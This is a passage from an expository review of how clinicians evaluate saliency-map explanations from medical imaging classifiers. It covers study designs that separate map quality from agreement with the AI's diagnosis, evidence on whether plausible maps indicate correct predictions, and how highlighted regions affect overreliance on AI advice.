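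Blinding fails if the map gives the diagnosis away. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested explanations of image classifiers on 950 online workers. In one task, 50 workers saw a photograph of a bird and four Grad-CAM maps, each for a different species, without the species names. They had to choose the map for the correct species and the map for the species the network had predicted. Guessing would be right 25% of the time for each choice.

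| Share choosing the right map | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Map for the correct species | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Map for the predicted species | 69.2% | 53.6% |

The workers could often tell which species the network favoured from the maps alone. Doctors may be able to infer the AI's diagnosis from a single map, since colour over a hazy lung suggests pneumonia. Researchers should therefore ask doctors who haven't been told the AI's diagnosis to guess it, and then check whether their ratings depend on the guess. A doctor who wrongly assumes that the AI shares her diagnosis could rate the map as generously as a doctor who does agree with the AI.

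People may often fail to guess an AI's answer when that answer is wrong. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), 150 online workers tried to guess the incorrect label a network had given an image. Seeing visual explanations lowered their accuracy by roughly 10%.

The bird experiment also shows why researchers need a blinded condition. In a separate task, Kim and colleagues showed workers one prediction at a time with its map and asked whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps, the workers believed 72.4% of the correct bird predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well the map covered the object. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but the workers were not bird experts and had made no identification of their own to confirm. They may have trusted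 the predictions because they came with explanations.

In *Shape and Margin-Aware Lung Nodule Classification in Low-dose CT Images* (2018), radiologists classified lung nodules from CT scans and described features such as shape and margin without seeing the saliency maps. The researchers then compared those descriptions with the areas that different methods had highlighted. The radiologists' opinion of the AI couldn't affect the comparison, but whoever matches the descriptions to the maps also needs to be unaware of the AI's diagnosis. This method measures how much a map overlaps with what radiologists report, so it doesn't measure how plausible they would find the map.

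### Swapping the map

Researchers can also keep the diagnosis the same and replace the saliency map with a meaningless one. If ratings only reflect agreement with the diagnosis, doctors will rate the meaningless map as highly as the real one.

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran such an experiment with 1,058 online workers, who guessed people's ages from photographs. Everyone in the comparison saw predictions from the same network. One group also saw that network's saliency maps, which highlighted the eyes, mouth and lines on the face. Another saw maps from a network trained to rely partly on the background, and a third saw random maps unrelated to the face. At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how easy the explanations were to understand and how reasonable they seemed.

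The real maps received an average rating of 5.37, the maps from the faulty network 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. Participants evidently saw some difference, but maps with no connection to the face still scored above the middle of the scale. Trust, measured by how close people's guesses were to the prediction, didn't differ significantly. One participant who had noticed that the AI was poor at recognising faces explained that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

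These ratings are weaker evidence about plausibility than they seem. The question combined ease of understanding with reasonableness, and a random map can be easy to understand. Each participant gave one rating for the whole experiment, so Chu and colleagues couldn't compare ratings of maps for predictions the participant agreed with and predictions they didn't. The participants were also not experts, and a doctor looking for a collapsed lung may be less tolerant of a map that highlights the wrong place.

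Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists some artificial maps in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*. Three radiologists read 160 chest X-rays with the AI's prediction, first without a map and then with one, and rated each map's usefulness. Most maps came from Grad-CAM or from a method based on attention, a mechanism that some newer networks use to weigh parts of the image. The team drew 10 maps from outlines of the actual collapsed lung and generated another 10 at random.

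In the study by Wollek and colleagues, radiologists found the artificial maps useful in 19 of 30 readings where the AI had correctly detected a collapsed lung. They found the maps not useful in 26 of 30 readings where the AI had missed one. These counts suggest that all the lesion-shaped maps accompanied correct predictions and all the random maps accompanied missed diagnoses. If so, the radiologists may have disliked the random maps, the wrong predictions or both. To find out which, the study would have needed to pair each kind of map with both kinds of prediction.

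Which replacement to use depends on what the researchers want to rule out:

- A shifted map keeps the shape and colours of the original but moves them to the wrong place, so it tests whether doctors attend to location.
- A random map tests whether they attend to the map at all, though its odd appearance may give it away.
- A map for another diagnosis on the same image tests whether they can tell what the map explains. It is a fair test only if the two maps look different, which they often don't with plain gradients.
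- A map from another patient looks like a real one, because it is one.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used the last approach with written explanations. Participants judged how large a model's error was. Some saw an explanation the AI had generated for that case, some saw one generated for a different case, and some saw none. The researchers created the swapped set by shuffling the real explanations, so both sets were equally well written. Accuracy was 47.9% with real explanations, 45.8% with swapped ones and 45.0% with none. Confidence was 3.95, 3.90 and 3.81 respectively, and the difference between real and swapped explanations wasn't statistically significant.

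It would be best to shuffle medical maps only among patients with the same AI diagnosis and similar anatomy. Otherwise a map of one patient's large tumour may highlight a healthy part of another patient's brain, and doctors will reject it for reasons largely unrelated to how well they judge ordinary maps.

Researchers should record what doctors do as well as how they rate the maps, because explanations can affect behavior without affecting reported trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) combined classifiers of different accuracy with faithful or random explanations. With the most accurate classifier, people reported the same trust whichever explanations they saw, but they followed its recommendations more often when the explanations were faithful.

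### Changing the diagnosis beside the map

The most direct test keeps the image and the map the same and randomly changes the diagnosis shown with them. Half the doctors might see a map of a lung nodule labelled "malignant", and the other half might see the same map labelled "benign". Any difference in ratings must come from the label, because nothing else differs on average between the two groups.

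Doctors may rate a saliency map higher when the AI's label is "malignant" because the map explains that label better, for example by highlighting a nodule's ragged edge, which suggests cancer. To test whether the ratings reflect agreement instead, researchers can compare them with each doctor's own first diagnosis. If the map simply suits "malignant" better, that label will raise ratings among all the doctors, including those who first called the nodule benign. If agreement drives the ratings, the label will raise them among doctors who first said "malignant" and lower them among those who first said "benign".

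The test works best with two diagnoses that depend on the same part of the image, such as a benign and a malignant nodule or two grades of a brain tumour. If the diagnoses depend on different parts, doctors have good reason to change their rating when the label changes. For example, a map that highlights the lower right lung fits pneumonia but not heart failure.

Randomly assigning doctors one of two questions would separate honest answers from biased ones. Half the doctors could rate how well the map fits their clinical judgment, and the rest could rate whether it marks the features relevant to the displayed diagnosis. Doctors who reject the diagnosis have less reason to give a low rating on the second question. If they still rate the map lower than doctors who accept the diagnosis, that would suggest that their opinion of the diagnosis has affected how they see the map.

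This design partly deceives participants, since the AI did not produce every diagnosis they see. Researchers would need an ethics committee's approval and archived images of patients whose care could not be affected, and they would need to explain the deception to participants afterwards. They could also warn participants beforehand that some diagnoses may have been altered, though this might make doctors unusually suspicious.

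### Choosing the cases

A study that uses only the AI's real diagnoses needs four kinds of reading: correct predictions that doctors agree with, correct ones they reject, wrong ones they agree with and wrong ones they reject. Typical test sets contain many of the first kind and few of the others. The neurosurgeon study had almost no readings in which surgeons agreed with a wrong prediction, apart from those of one scan whose label is in doubt.

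Rosenbacke (2025) names the errors that can follow. In false confirmation, the AI supports a clinician's wrong diagnosis. In false conflict, a wrong AI persuades a clinician who was right, and in true conflict, a clinician who is wrong doesn't follow the AI's correct advice. Rosbach and colleagues report that in Rosenbacke's study of doctors assessing the risk of repeated ear infections, false confirmation accounted for two-thirds of all errors, and almost no one revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed. A study of ratings should therefore include cases where the doctor agrees with a wrong AI prediction.

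Cases where clinicians would have reached the AI's diagnosis without seeing it may not be rare. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* ran the AI in the background during some consultations without showing its suggestions. When the AI was wrong, physicians independently gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 of these consultations (40%). When they could see its wrong suggestion, they matched it in 29 of 51 (57%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Counting all 29 matches as overreliance would therefore probably include many that would have happened anyway.

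*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) recommends also testing explanations on low-quality models, whose predictions differ substantially from what people believe. Doctors will disagree with these models more often, but may soon lose trust in them, as the students and radiographers did. Researchers could instead use a good model and include more of the cases it gets wrong, though doctors would then see more mistakes than they would in a clinic.

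The images with wrong predictions also have to be about as difficult as those with right ones. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* gave doctors and medical students invented AI diagnoses for 21 eardrum images. Only three of the diagnoses were wrong, and participants were already less accurate on those three images without AI support, so the effect of wrong advice was mixed up with the difficulty of the images. Three images also can't represent all the ways an AI can be wrong.

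Researchers could run a pilot study in which other doctors read the images without AI, then select images on which about 30% to 70% of those doctors agree with the AI. They should do this for both right and wrong predictions. Every map in the main study would then get ratings from doctors who agree with the AI's prediction and doctors who disagree. With 20 doctors, 10 wrong predictions and 40% agreement, the main study would collect 80 ratings from doctors who made the same mistake as the AI and 120 from doctors who didn't. Those ratings would still cover only 10 maps of wrong predictions, so adding images would help more than adding doctors.

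If the AI can read the doctor's notes, it has to make its prediction before the doctor records a diagnosis. In the 2025 trial *From Tool to Teammate*, some clinicians consulted an AI after giving their own opinion. In a sample of those cases, the AI's output contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Such agreement means little because the AI may have copied the clinician's diagnoses. An image classifier that receives only the scan doesn't have this problem.

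### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Doctors rate the maps for 300 readings, and the AI is right in 200 of them. Each cell gives the average rating on a scale of 0 to 10, with the number of readings in brackets.

| Invented data | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor initially agreed | 7.0 (180) | 7.0 (30) |
| Doctor initially disagreed | 4.0 (20) | 4.0 (70) |
| All readings | 6.7 (200) | 4.9 (100) |

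From the bottom row, it seems that doctors can recognise the maps of correct predictions, which score 1.8 points higher. But among doctors who agreed with the AI, the maps of right and wrong predictions both average 7.0, and among those who disagreed, both average 4.0. Doctors agreed with 90% of the right predictions and only 30% of the wrong ones, and agreement is worth 3 points:

$$(0.90 - 0.30) \times 3.0 = 1.8$$

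In these data, doctors' prior agreement with the AI accounts for the whole difference in ratings between correct and incorrect predictions. A high rating indicates that the doctor shared the AI's diagnosis, but once we know that, the rating adds no information about whether the AI was right. Agreement is itself informative, because the doctors knew enough to agree with correct predictions more often. But a researcher could have measured agreement from their first diagnoses, without showing them any saliency maps.

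### A regression for the ratings

Real data are messier, and a regression can allow for several influences at once. Chu and colleagues analysed guesses about age with a model that had separate terms for each person and each photograph, and the same approach suits ratings of maps. Let $R_{ij}$ be doctor $i$'s rating of the map for image $j$:

$$R_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_A A_{ij} + \beta_C C_j + \beta_O O_j + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

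$A_{ij}$ is 1 if the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's prediction and 0 if it didn't, so $\beta_A$ is the number of rating points associated with initial agreement. $C_j$ is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong, so $\beta_C$ is the difference in rating between correct and incorrect predictions when everything else is the same. If we leave out overlap, the invented table has $\beta_0 = 4$, $\beta_A = 3$ and $\beta_C = 0$.

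$O_j$ is the overlap between the map and the lesion, from 0 to 1. Wollek and colleagues used the share of the highlighted area that falls inside the lesion. If 100 of 400 highlighted pixels are inside the lesion, the share is 0.25. They calculated this share at different cut-offs for what counts as highlighted and combined the results into a single score. A map that colours the whole chest scores low, but a single dot inside a large tumour gets a perfect score. Dividing the shared area by the total area that the highlighting and the lesion cover together gives both maps low scores. If doctors look at where the colour is, $\beta_O$ should be positive. An image without a lesion has no overlap to measure, so researchers need to analyse false alarms separately.

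The term $u_i$ is how much higher or lower doctor $i$ rates maps in general, and $v_j$ is how much image $j$ raises or lowers everyone's ratings, for whatever reason. The term $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the variation that the model doesn't explain. Including $u_i$ and $v_j$ also stops the regression from treating 25 ratings by one surgeon as if they came from 25 surgeons.

The usual way of fitting $u_i$ and $v_j$ treats them as random and unrelated to agreement. If clear images raise both agreement and ratings, that assumption is false, and $\beta_A$ will include part of the effect of clarity. Adding to the regression the share of doctors who agreed with the AI on each image, and the share of images on which each doctor agreed, solves most of this problem. $\beta_A$ then measures how ratings of the same map differ between doctors who agreed with the AI and doctors who did not, after allowing for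 how each doctor usually rates. Giving every image its own constant would also work, but the regression could not then estimate $\beta_C$ or $\beta_O$, because neither correctness nor overlap varies within an image.

Another term, $\beta_{AO} A_{ij} O_j$, tests the prediction from the belief-bias experiments. If doctors who agree with a diagnosis don't look closely at its map, overlap will matter less to their ratings, and $\beta_{AO}$ will be negative. Researchers can also add a term for the AI's diagnosis, in case some diagnoses produce tidier maps.

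The equation treats a rise from 3 to 4 as equal to a rise from 8 to 9, but doctors may not mean them as equal. *Quality Without Usefulness* analysed its confidence ratings with a cumulative link mixed model, which uses only the order of the answers. This model can include the same terms as the equation, but its coefficients are not in rating points.

Researchers should use initial agreement in the regression, not final agreement. A persuasive map can change a doctor's final diagnosis, so comparing only doctors who ended up agreeing with the AI would mix those whom the map convinced with those who agreed from the start. To study persuasion separately, researchers can test whether doctors who initially disagreed were more likely to switch to the AI's diagnosis after seeing the map if they rated it higher.

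Even a large $\beta_A$ doesn't prove that doctors are rating the diagnosis instead of the map. When two radiologists read the same film, only one may notice a faint haze in the lower right lung. She diagnoses pneumonia, agrees with the AI and rates the map highly because it marks what she saw. Her colleague sees no haze, disagrees and finds the map baffling. Both have judged the map honestly, but the regression would attribute the difference in their ratings to agreement. Randomly changing the displayed diagnosis avoids this problem, because doctors who noticed the haze are then equally likely to see either diagnosis.

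## Whether plausible highlights mark correct predictions

Even if doctors rated saliency maps without regard to the diagnosis, their ratings would help them catch errors only if correct predictions came with more plausible maps than wrong ones. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, call this property informative plausibility. Ideally, an explanation is plausible exactly when the prediction is correct. Real maps can only approach this ideal, so researchers look for a difference in plausibility between correct and wrong predictions. The team wants developers to test a method's faithfulness before testing its informative plausibility.

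### Measuring it without doctors

Comparing right and wrong predictions takes hundreds of maps, more than most doctors have time to rate, so Jin and colleagues replaced the doctor's rating with a computed score. The simplest version, feature portion (FP), is the share of a map's colour that falls inside the region a doctor would consider important. It is much like Wollek and colleagues' overlap score.

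Neurosurgeons expect a map to favour the MRI sequences that matter most, so the team calculated this share separately for each sequence $m$ and took a weighted average, which it calls modality-specific feature importance (MSFI):

$$\text{MSFI} = \frac{\sum_m \varphi_m \,\text{FP}_m}{\sum_m \varphi_m}$$

The weight $\varphi_m$ is the Shapley value of sequence $m$, which is the accuracy the sequence adds to the model, averaged over every order in which the sequences could be added. Suppose there are two sequences, and the model is right 50% of the time with neither, 80% with the first alone, 60% with the second alone and 90% with both. The first sequence adds 30 points in either order and the second adds 10. If 60% of the colour on the first sequence and 20% of the colour on the second fall inside the tumour, the MSFI is (30 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.2) / 40 = 0.5.

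MSFI is only a rough substitute for a doctor's opinion. Its correlation with neurosurgeons' average ratings was 0.59, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation in the ratings unexplained. The unweighted share correlated almost as strongly, at 0.57. The ratings are not a firm standard either, because agreement among the neurosurgeons was low. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53, and researchers usually want at least 0.667.

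### Results for 16 kinds of map

Jin and colleagues applied 16 methods to glioma grading and 12 of them to detecting tears in the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. For each task they trained five networks that differed only in their random starting values. On average, the glioma networks graded 89% of the test scans correctly.

Six of the 16 methods gave significantly higher scores to right glioma predictions than to wrong ones. These are the median scores for five of the 16:

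| Method | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Significantly higher when right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.55 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Feature ablation | 0.70 | 0.48 | Yes |
| DeepLift | 0.83 | 0.75 | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | 0.39 | 0.39 | No |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.04 | No |

Occlusion slides a blank patch across the scan and records how the model's output changes. Feature ablation blanks out whole segments, and DeepLift compares the scan with a neutral reference image. Median scores for right and wrong predictions differed clearly for occlusion and feature ablation, but even then the scores overlapped too much for a surgeon to use them to tell which individual predictions were right. SmoothGrad, which produced the maps that the neurosurgeons rated in the 2024 study, had the same median score for right and wrong predictions.

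Tumour type accounts for some of the difference. With every method, maps for high-grade gliomas scored higher than maps for lower-grade ones. Among scans the model classified as high grade, only the scores for occlusion and feature ablation still distinguished correct predictions from incorrect ones. No method's scores did so among scans classified as lower grade. A surgeon who learned to distrust implausible maps might therefore mostly be distrusting lower-grade predictions, including correct ones.

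The test also included few wrong predictions, about 39 of 370 (five networks on the same 74 test scans), so it could easily have missed a modest difference. The networks probably failed on many of the same scans, which makes the significant differences less certain than their p-values suggest. In their other 2022 comparison of these methods, Jin and colleagues found significant differences for 12 of the 16, including SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. That comparison used networks trained on different parts of the data and calculated the weights slightly differently. The scores of right and wrong predictions overlapped there too.

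On the knee scans, each method's medians for right and wrong predictions differed by at most 0.02. This is unsurprising, because the maps had done no better than random maps at identifying what the knee networks relied on.

The glioma scores rose with the probability the model gave its own prediction, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.60. But the software can display that probability directly, without a map. Jin and colleagues write that the maps may reveal information the model already has, such as its probability, but not whether the prediction is correct.

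An earlier chest X-ray benchmark also found better maps where the model was more confident. It compared maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its maps overlapped the outlines 24% less on average than outlines by a separate group of radiologists did. Overlap rose with the model's confidence (rank correlation 0.29). Part of this correlation came from the calculation, which blanked the map whenever the model's probability fell below a cut-off, so there was no overlap in those cases. A second analysis avoided this problem by checking only whether the map's brightest point fell on a finding that was present. In that analysis, higher confidence was associated with better maps for four of the ten findings.

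In the same benchmark, the model detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices very accurately, but the brightest point of the saliency map fell on the device in only 36% of the X-rays that contained one.

### Predicting lymph-node spread in rectal cancer

In *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?*, Kobayashi, Takamizawa and colleagues (2023) had specialists score the maps directly. The team collected MRI scans and records from 900 patients with rectal cancer at one institution. After each patient's surgery, pathologists reported whether the cancer had spread to the pelvic lymph nodes. The team trained its model on 661 patients, used 60 for validation and tested it on 100. It used the remaining 79, whose records were incomplete, only for preliminary training.

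The model was a transformer, a network built on attention. It used the MRI scan and 18 clinical items, such as age, tumour markers and lymph node size. The team combined the attention values with gradients to make a map of each scan.

The team chose to predict spread before surgery partly because it is difficult, and an easy task would have produced few doubtful predictions. The model was right for 60 of the 100 test patients. Predicting "no spread" for everyone would have been right for 57.

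A radiologist, a colorectal surgeon and a radiation oncologist, each with more than ten years' experience, agreed on a score for every map in the validation and test sets. All three belonged to the research team, but they scored the maps without knowing the pathologists' findings.

| Score | Where the map was brightest | Share of test maps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the pelvic lymph node area | 18% |
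| 2 | That area and other areas about equally | 44% |
| 3 | Mainly other areas | 38% |

The scores had almost no correlation with whether the prediction was correct (0.03 in the test set, p = 0.78; −0.05 in the validation set, p = 0.69). Because 1 was the best score, a negative correlation would have meant that more plausible maps tended to accompany correct predictions.

However, a sample of 100 is too small to rule out a useful relationship. A rough 95% confidence interval for the test correlation, calculated from the published figures, runs from −0.17 to 0.22. At a correlation of −0.17, predictions scored 1 would be right about 23 percentage points more often than those scored 3.

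The specialists also ranked the 18 clinical items by relevance to lymph-node spread, and the team compared this ranking with the model's attention to each item. The average correlation was only 0.11. Closer agreement wasn't associated with correct predictions either (−0.03, p = 0.77).

Kobayashi and colleagues then asked whether the scores could add anything to a standard estimate of the model's uncertainty. They ran the model 100 times for each patient, shifting the scan slightly and sometimes flipping it. If the predicted probability varied a lot between runs, the prediction was probably less reliable. They used the validation patients to fit a logistic regression that converts this variance, $v$, into an uncertainty score between 0 and 1:

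$$u = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 v)}}$$

The fraction is the estimated probability that the prediction is right, and $b_0$ and $b_1$ are constants fitted to the data. A second version of the estimator also received the specialists' agreement with the map, $a_{\text{image}}$, and with the clinical ranking, $a_{\text{table}}$:

$$u = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 v + b_2 a_{\text{image}} + b_3 a_{\text{table}})}}$$

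If plausible maps indicated correct predictions, the version that used the specialists' scores should have been better at identifying errors. In the test set, the correlation between uncertainty and correctness was −0.30 without the scores and −0.28 with them. The team concluded that the scores had no significant effect.

The scores may even have made the estimator worse. The team measured performance by the AUC, the chance that the model gives a patient with spread a higher probability than a patient without it. When the estimator used the variance alone, the AUC was 0.97 among the 20 patients with the lowest uncertainty and 0.68 among all 100. When it also used the specialists' scores, no group the team examined had an AUC above 0.79. But groups of 20 are small, and 60 validation patients are few for fitting two extra constants, so the scores may have added mostly noise.

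The study covers one hospital, one model and one way of making saliency maps, and a more accurate model might have given a different result. Still, it suggests that showing doctors the variance would have helped them more than asking them to inspect the map.

### Why the link can fail

Kobayashi's specialists scored the location of the bright areas on the map, but a model can use the right region and still make the wrong prediction. Inflammation can enlarge a lymph node that contains no cancer, and a node with a tiny deposit of cancer can look normal on MRI. In both cases, a map centred on the nodes would look plausible, but the prediction could be wrong.

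A correct prediction can also have an implausible map. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a public collection of brain tumour images in which the type of tumour can be predicted from information outside the tumour. A network could predict correctly from that information, and a faithful map would then highlight healthy tissue or the background.

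If a map highlights the wrong place, the model or the mapping method may be at fault, and usually no one can tell which. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that separates the two. The researchers used about 45,000 brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and trained networks to predict measurements of single brain structures, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. Brain measurements tend to vary together, so a network might estimate the size of one structure by relying on the size of another. The researchers therefore statistically removed the variation that each measurement shared with the rest of the brain, and trained the networks to predict what was left.

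To check that the remaining information came from the intended structure, the researchers blanked out that structure and trained new networks on the altered scans. Networks trained on whole scans explained 74% of the variation in the brightness of the pallidum, a structure deep in the brain, while those trained with the pallidum blanked out explained none. The brain stem was the main exception, with 31% of the variation still predictable. Colour far from the structure was therefore very probably an error of the mapping method.

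Grad-CAM often missed the right structure. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction back through the network's layers, highlighted large areas irrelevant to the task. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate, including on a more realistic task with scattered white-matter lesions. The ranking reversed on everyday photographs, which may explain why methods that look convincing in computer-science papers do badly on brain scans.

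SmoothGrad's success is hard to reconcile with the earlier test on artificial tumours, where only 3% of the colour in its maps of the relevant sequence fell inside the tumour. Siegel and colleagues smoothed the maps and removed weak values before scoring them, but Jin and colleagues kept the weak values, so scattered speckle would have counted more heavily in their test. The networks and tasks also differed. Good results on one kind of scan are therefore not enough to show that SmoothGrad works on another.

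Unfaithful maps weaken the link between plausibility and correctness even when the model's attention is a good guide. Suppose a model looks in the expected place for a share $t$ of its predictions. Let $f$ be the share of maps that are faithful, and $q$ the share of unfaithful maps that look plausible anyway. The share of maps that look plausible is then

$$p = f\,t + (1 - f)\,q$$

Suppose a hypothetical model relies on the expected part of the image for 90% of its correct predictions and 50% of its incorrect ones. If all its saliency maps were faithful, they would look plausible at those same rates, a gap of 40 percentage points. If only half the maps were faithful and half of the unfaithful ones looked plausible by chance, the rates would be 70% and 50%, and the gap would shrink to 20 points.

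### Tests from 2026

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined three lung cancer models with LIME, a method that alters parts of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. The highlights were consistently outside the lung tissue for wrong predictions and concentrated inside it for right ones. However, a map can highlight areas inside the lung and still miss the tumour. The three models also gave nearly identical predictions with very different explanations, so a doctor's opinion of a map would depend on which model the hospital used.

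*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tests this question more directly. Saliency maps could not identify individual errors after chest X-ray models moved to a new hospital. The relationship between plausibility and correctness differed between hospitals, and for the convolutional network it reversed.

The same paper points out that some maps merely rearrange the model's score. Many networks finish by averaging each feature map over its $Z$ cells and adding up the averages with fixed weights $w_k^c$. In the notation used earlier for Grad-CAM, with $b_c$ as a constant, the score is

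$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right) = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\right)$$

The expression in the last pair of brackets is the value of one cell in a class activation map, the method from which Grad-CAM developed. Apart from the constant, the score is the average of the map's cells. A map with cells of 8, 0, 0 and 0 produces the same score as a map with four cells of 2, so the position of the colour can still add information. But the overall strength of the colour gives a doctor no information beyond the model's score.

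### What a plausible map is worth

Suppose a model is right 88% of the time, as the AI was in the neurosurgeon study, and its maps look plausible at the invented rates of 70% for right predictions and 50% for wrong ones. Out of 1,000 predictions, we would expect:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map plausible | 616 | 60 | 676 | 91% |
| Map implausible | 264 | 60 | 324 | 81% |
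| All | 880 | 120 | 1,000 | 88% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a plausible map:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{plausible}) = \frac{0.88 \times 0.70}{0.88 \times 0.70 + 0.12 \times 0.50} \approx 0.91$$

Predictions with plausible maps are only three percentage points more likely to be right than predictions overall, and half of the wrong predictions have plausible maps. Predictions with implausible maps are almost seven points less likely to be right than predictions overall, but they are still right about four times out of five.

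Suppose a doctor who is right 82% of the time on her own, about the same as the neurosurgeons, follows the AI when its map looks plausible and otherwise uses her own diagnosis. If she is also right on 82% of the 324 cases with implausible maps, she would get about 266 of them right, compared with 264 for the AI. She would gain two correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients, and that gain would disappear if those scans were slightly harder for her than the average scan.

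The choice matters only when she and the AI disagree. The estimates below assume that there are two possible diagnoses, that her errors are unrelated to the AI's, and that she judges maps independently of her own diagnosis. The AI is right and she is wrong in 15.8% of cases (0.88 × 0.18), and the reverse happens in 9.8% (0.12 × 0.82). The AI is therefore right in 62% of their disagreements, close to the 65% in the neurosurgeon study (94 of 144). A plausible map raises this to 69%, and an implausible one lowers it to 49%.

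A plausible map should therefore make the clinician somewhat more willing to reconsider her diagnosis. If the map is implausible, the prediction is about as likely to be right as wrong, so she doesn't have a good enough reason to reject it. She would do better to look at the scan again, ask a colleague or consider how sure she is of this particular diagnosis.

Her rating will be less informative than this if she tends to rate a map lower because she disagrees with the diagnosis. If she called the maps for right and wrong predictions implausible equally often, the AI would still be right in 62% of disagreements, however she rated the map.

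The result also depends heavily on the two invented rates. With the model still right 88% of the time, other rates would give:

| Plausible maps among right predictions | Plausible maps among wrong predictions | Chance right if plausible | Chance right if implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 93% | 59% |
| 70% | 50% | 91% | 81% |
| 70% | 70% | 88% | 88% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 92% |

The top row uses the rates for the invented model when all its maps are faithful. In that case, the doctor would have good reason to prefer her own diagnosis when a map is implausible, and this habit would raise her overall accuracy to about 91%. The bottom row shows a reversal like the one found between hospitals. If she moved to a hospital with this reversal and kept the same habit, she would follow the AI on its less reliable predictions and overrule it on its more reliable ones.

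## How highlighted regions change acceptance of right and wrong advice

The estimates above assume that doctors use a prediction's map to decide how far to trust it. Researchers can test this by showing some doctors the diagnosis with highlighted regions and others the diagnosis alone, then comparing how often each group follows the AI when it is right and when it is wrong. Doctors who see highlights should follow more right advice and less wrong advice if the highlights help them check the AI, but more of both if the highlights only make it more persuasive.

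In most of these experiments, doctors see the AI's diagnosis from the start, so the results measure final agreement rather than acceptance. Doctors would sometimes have made the same wrong diagnosis without the AI, but random assignment largely balances this between those who see highlights and those who don't. Any remaining difference in agreement with wrong advice is a difference in overreliance.

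The source of the highlights also matters. A saliency map comes from the model and can mark the wrong place, while an arrow drawn by a researcher marks where an expert sees the disease. Some AI systems use a separate network to outline abnormal tissue, but the classifier may not have relied on that tissue. Experiments with drawn arrows can therefore show how doctors respond to accurate highlights, but not how they would respond to a real model's saliency maps.

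### Maps and text on chest X-rays

Kayser and colleagues took Grad-CAM maps from a working classifier and chose 80 chest X-rays so that the classifier was right on 70% of them. Each image appeared equally often with a map, a text explanation, both and neither. Participants, none of them a fully trained radiologist, saw one suggested finding per image, such as pneumonia, and answered "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present".

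Across all images, participants were about equally accurate in the four conditions. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they were right 6.2 percentage points less often with text alone than with maps alone, and 7.3 points less often than with both. The network learned to write from real radiology reports, so its text used a radiologist's phrasing and expressed a radiologist's degree of certainty.

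When the AI's suggestion was wrong, maps had an advantage only over text explanations. The team found no significant difference in these cases between maps and no explanation, so the study gives no good evidence that maps reduce overreliance compared with showing the suggestion alone.

Simple arithmetic shows how text could increase overreliance without lowering overall accuracy. Let $c$ be the share of suggestions that are right, $r$ the share of right suggestions that doctors follow and $o$ the share of wrong suggestions that they follow. When the only question is whether the suggested finding is present,

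$$\text{accuracy} = c\,r + (1-c)(1-o)$$

If highlights or text change $r$ by $\Delta r$ and $o$ by $\Delta o$, accuracy changes by

$$c\,\Delta r - (1-c)\,\Delta o$$

With $c = 0.7$, a 6.2-point rise in overreliance lowers accuracy by 1.9 points. To offset this, participants would have to follow 2.7 points more of the right suggestions, and they would then agree with the AI about 3.7 points more often overall. This is close to the 3.5-point difference Kayser and colleagues observed between agreement with text (67.3%) and the average in the other conditions (63.8%). The more accurate the AI, the more overreliance can rise without lowering average accuracy, provided participants also follow more of the right advice. If the AI is right 90% of the time, following one point more of its right advice offsets a nine-point rise in overreliance.

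The team also examined whether it mattered how correct the explanation was. It split the three radiologists' correctness scores into a lower and an upper half and gave a name to each of the four possible combinations:

| | Low-scoring explanation | High-scoring explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | "Revealing": a poor explanation exposes a wrong suggestion of collapsed lung tissue | "Misleading": a good explanation lends support to a wrong suggestion of bleeding in the lung |
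| AI right | "Confusing": a poor explanation casts doubt on a correct suggestion of aspiration (inhaled food or fluid) | "Convincing": a good explanation supports a correct suggestion of pneumonia |

Accuracy with maps fell by 4.9 points (p < 0.05) in the "misleading" and "confusing" combinations. In the other two combinations, maps and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation and by 4.5 points over maps alone. Maps alone therefore raised accuracy by only about 1.8 points over no explanation. Text was most dangerous in the "misleading" combination, where participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation.

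A hospital couldn't use these results to show doctors only the helpful explanations, because it would first have to know which suggestions were wrong. The comparison is also imperfect because the explanation's score determined which group an image fell into, so the groups for maps, text and no explanation contained somewhat different images. After the team corrected for the number of tests it ran, some differences were no longer significant, but the gain from combining maps and text remained significant.

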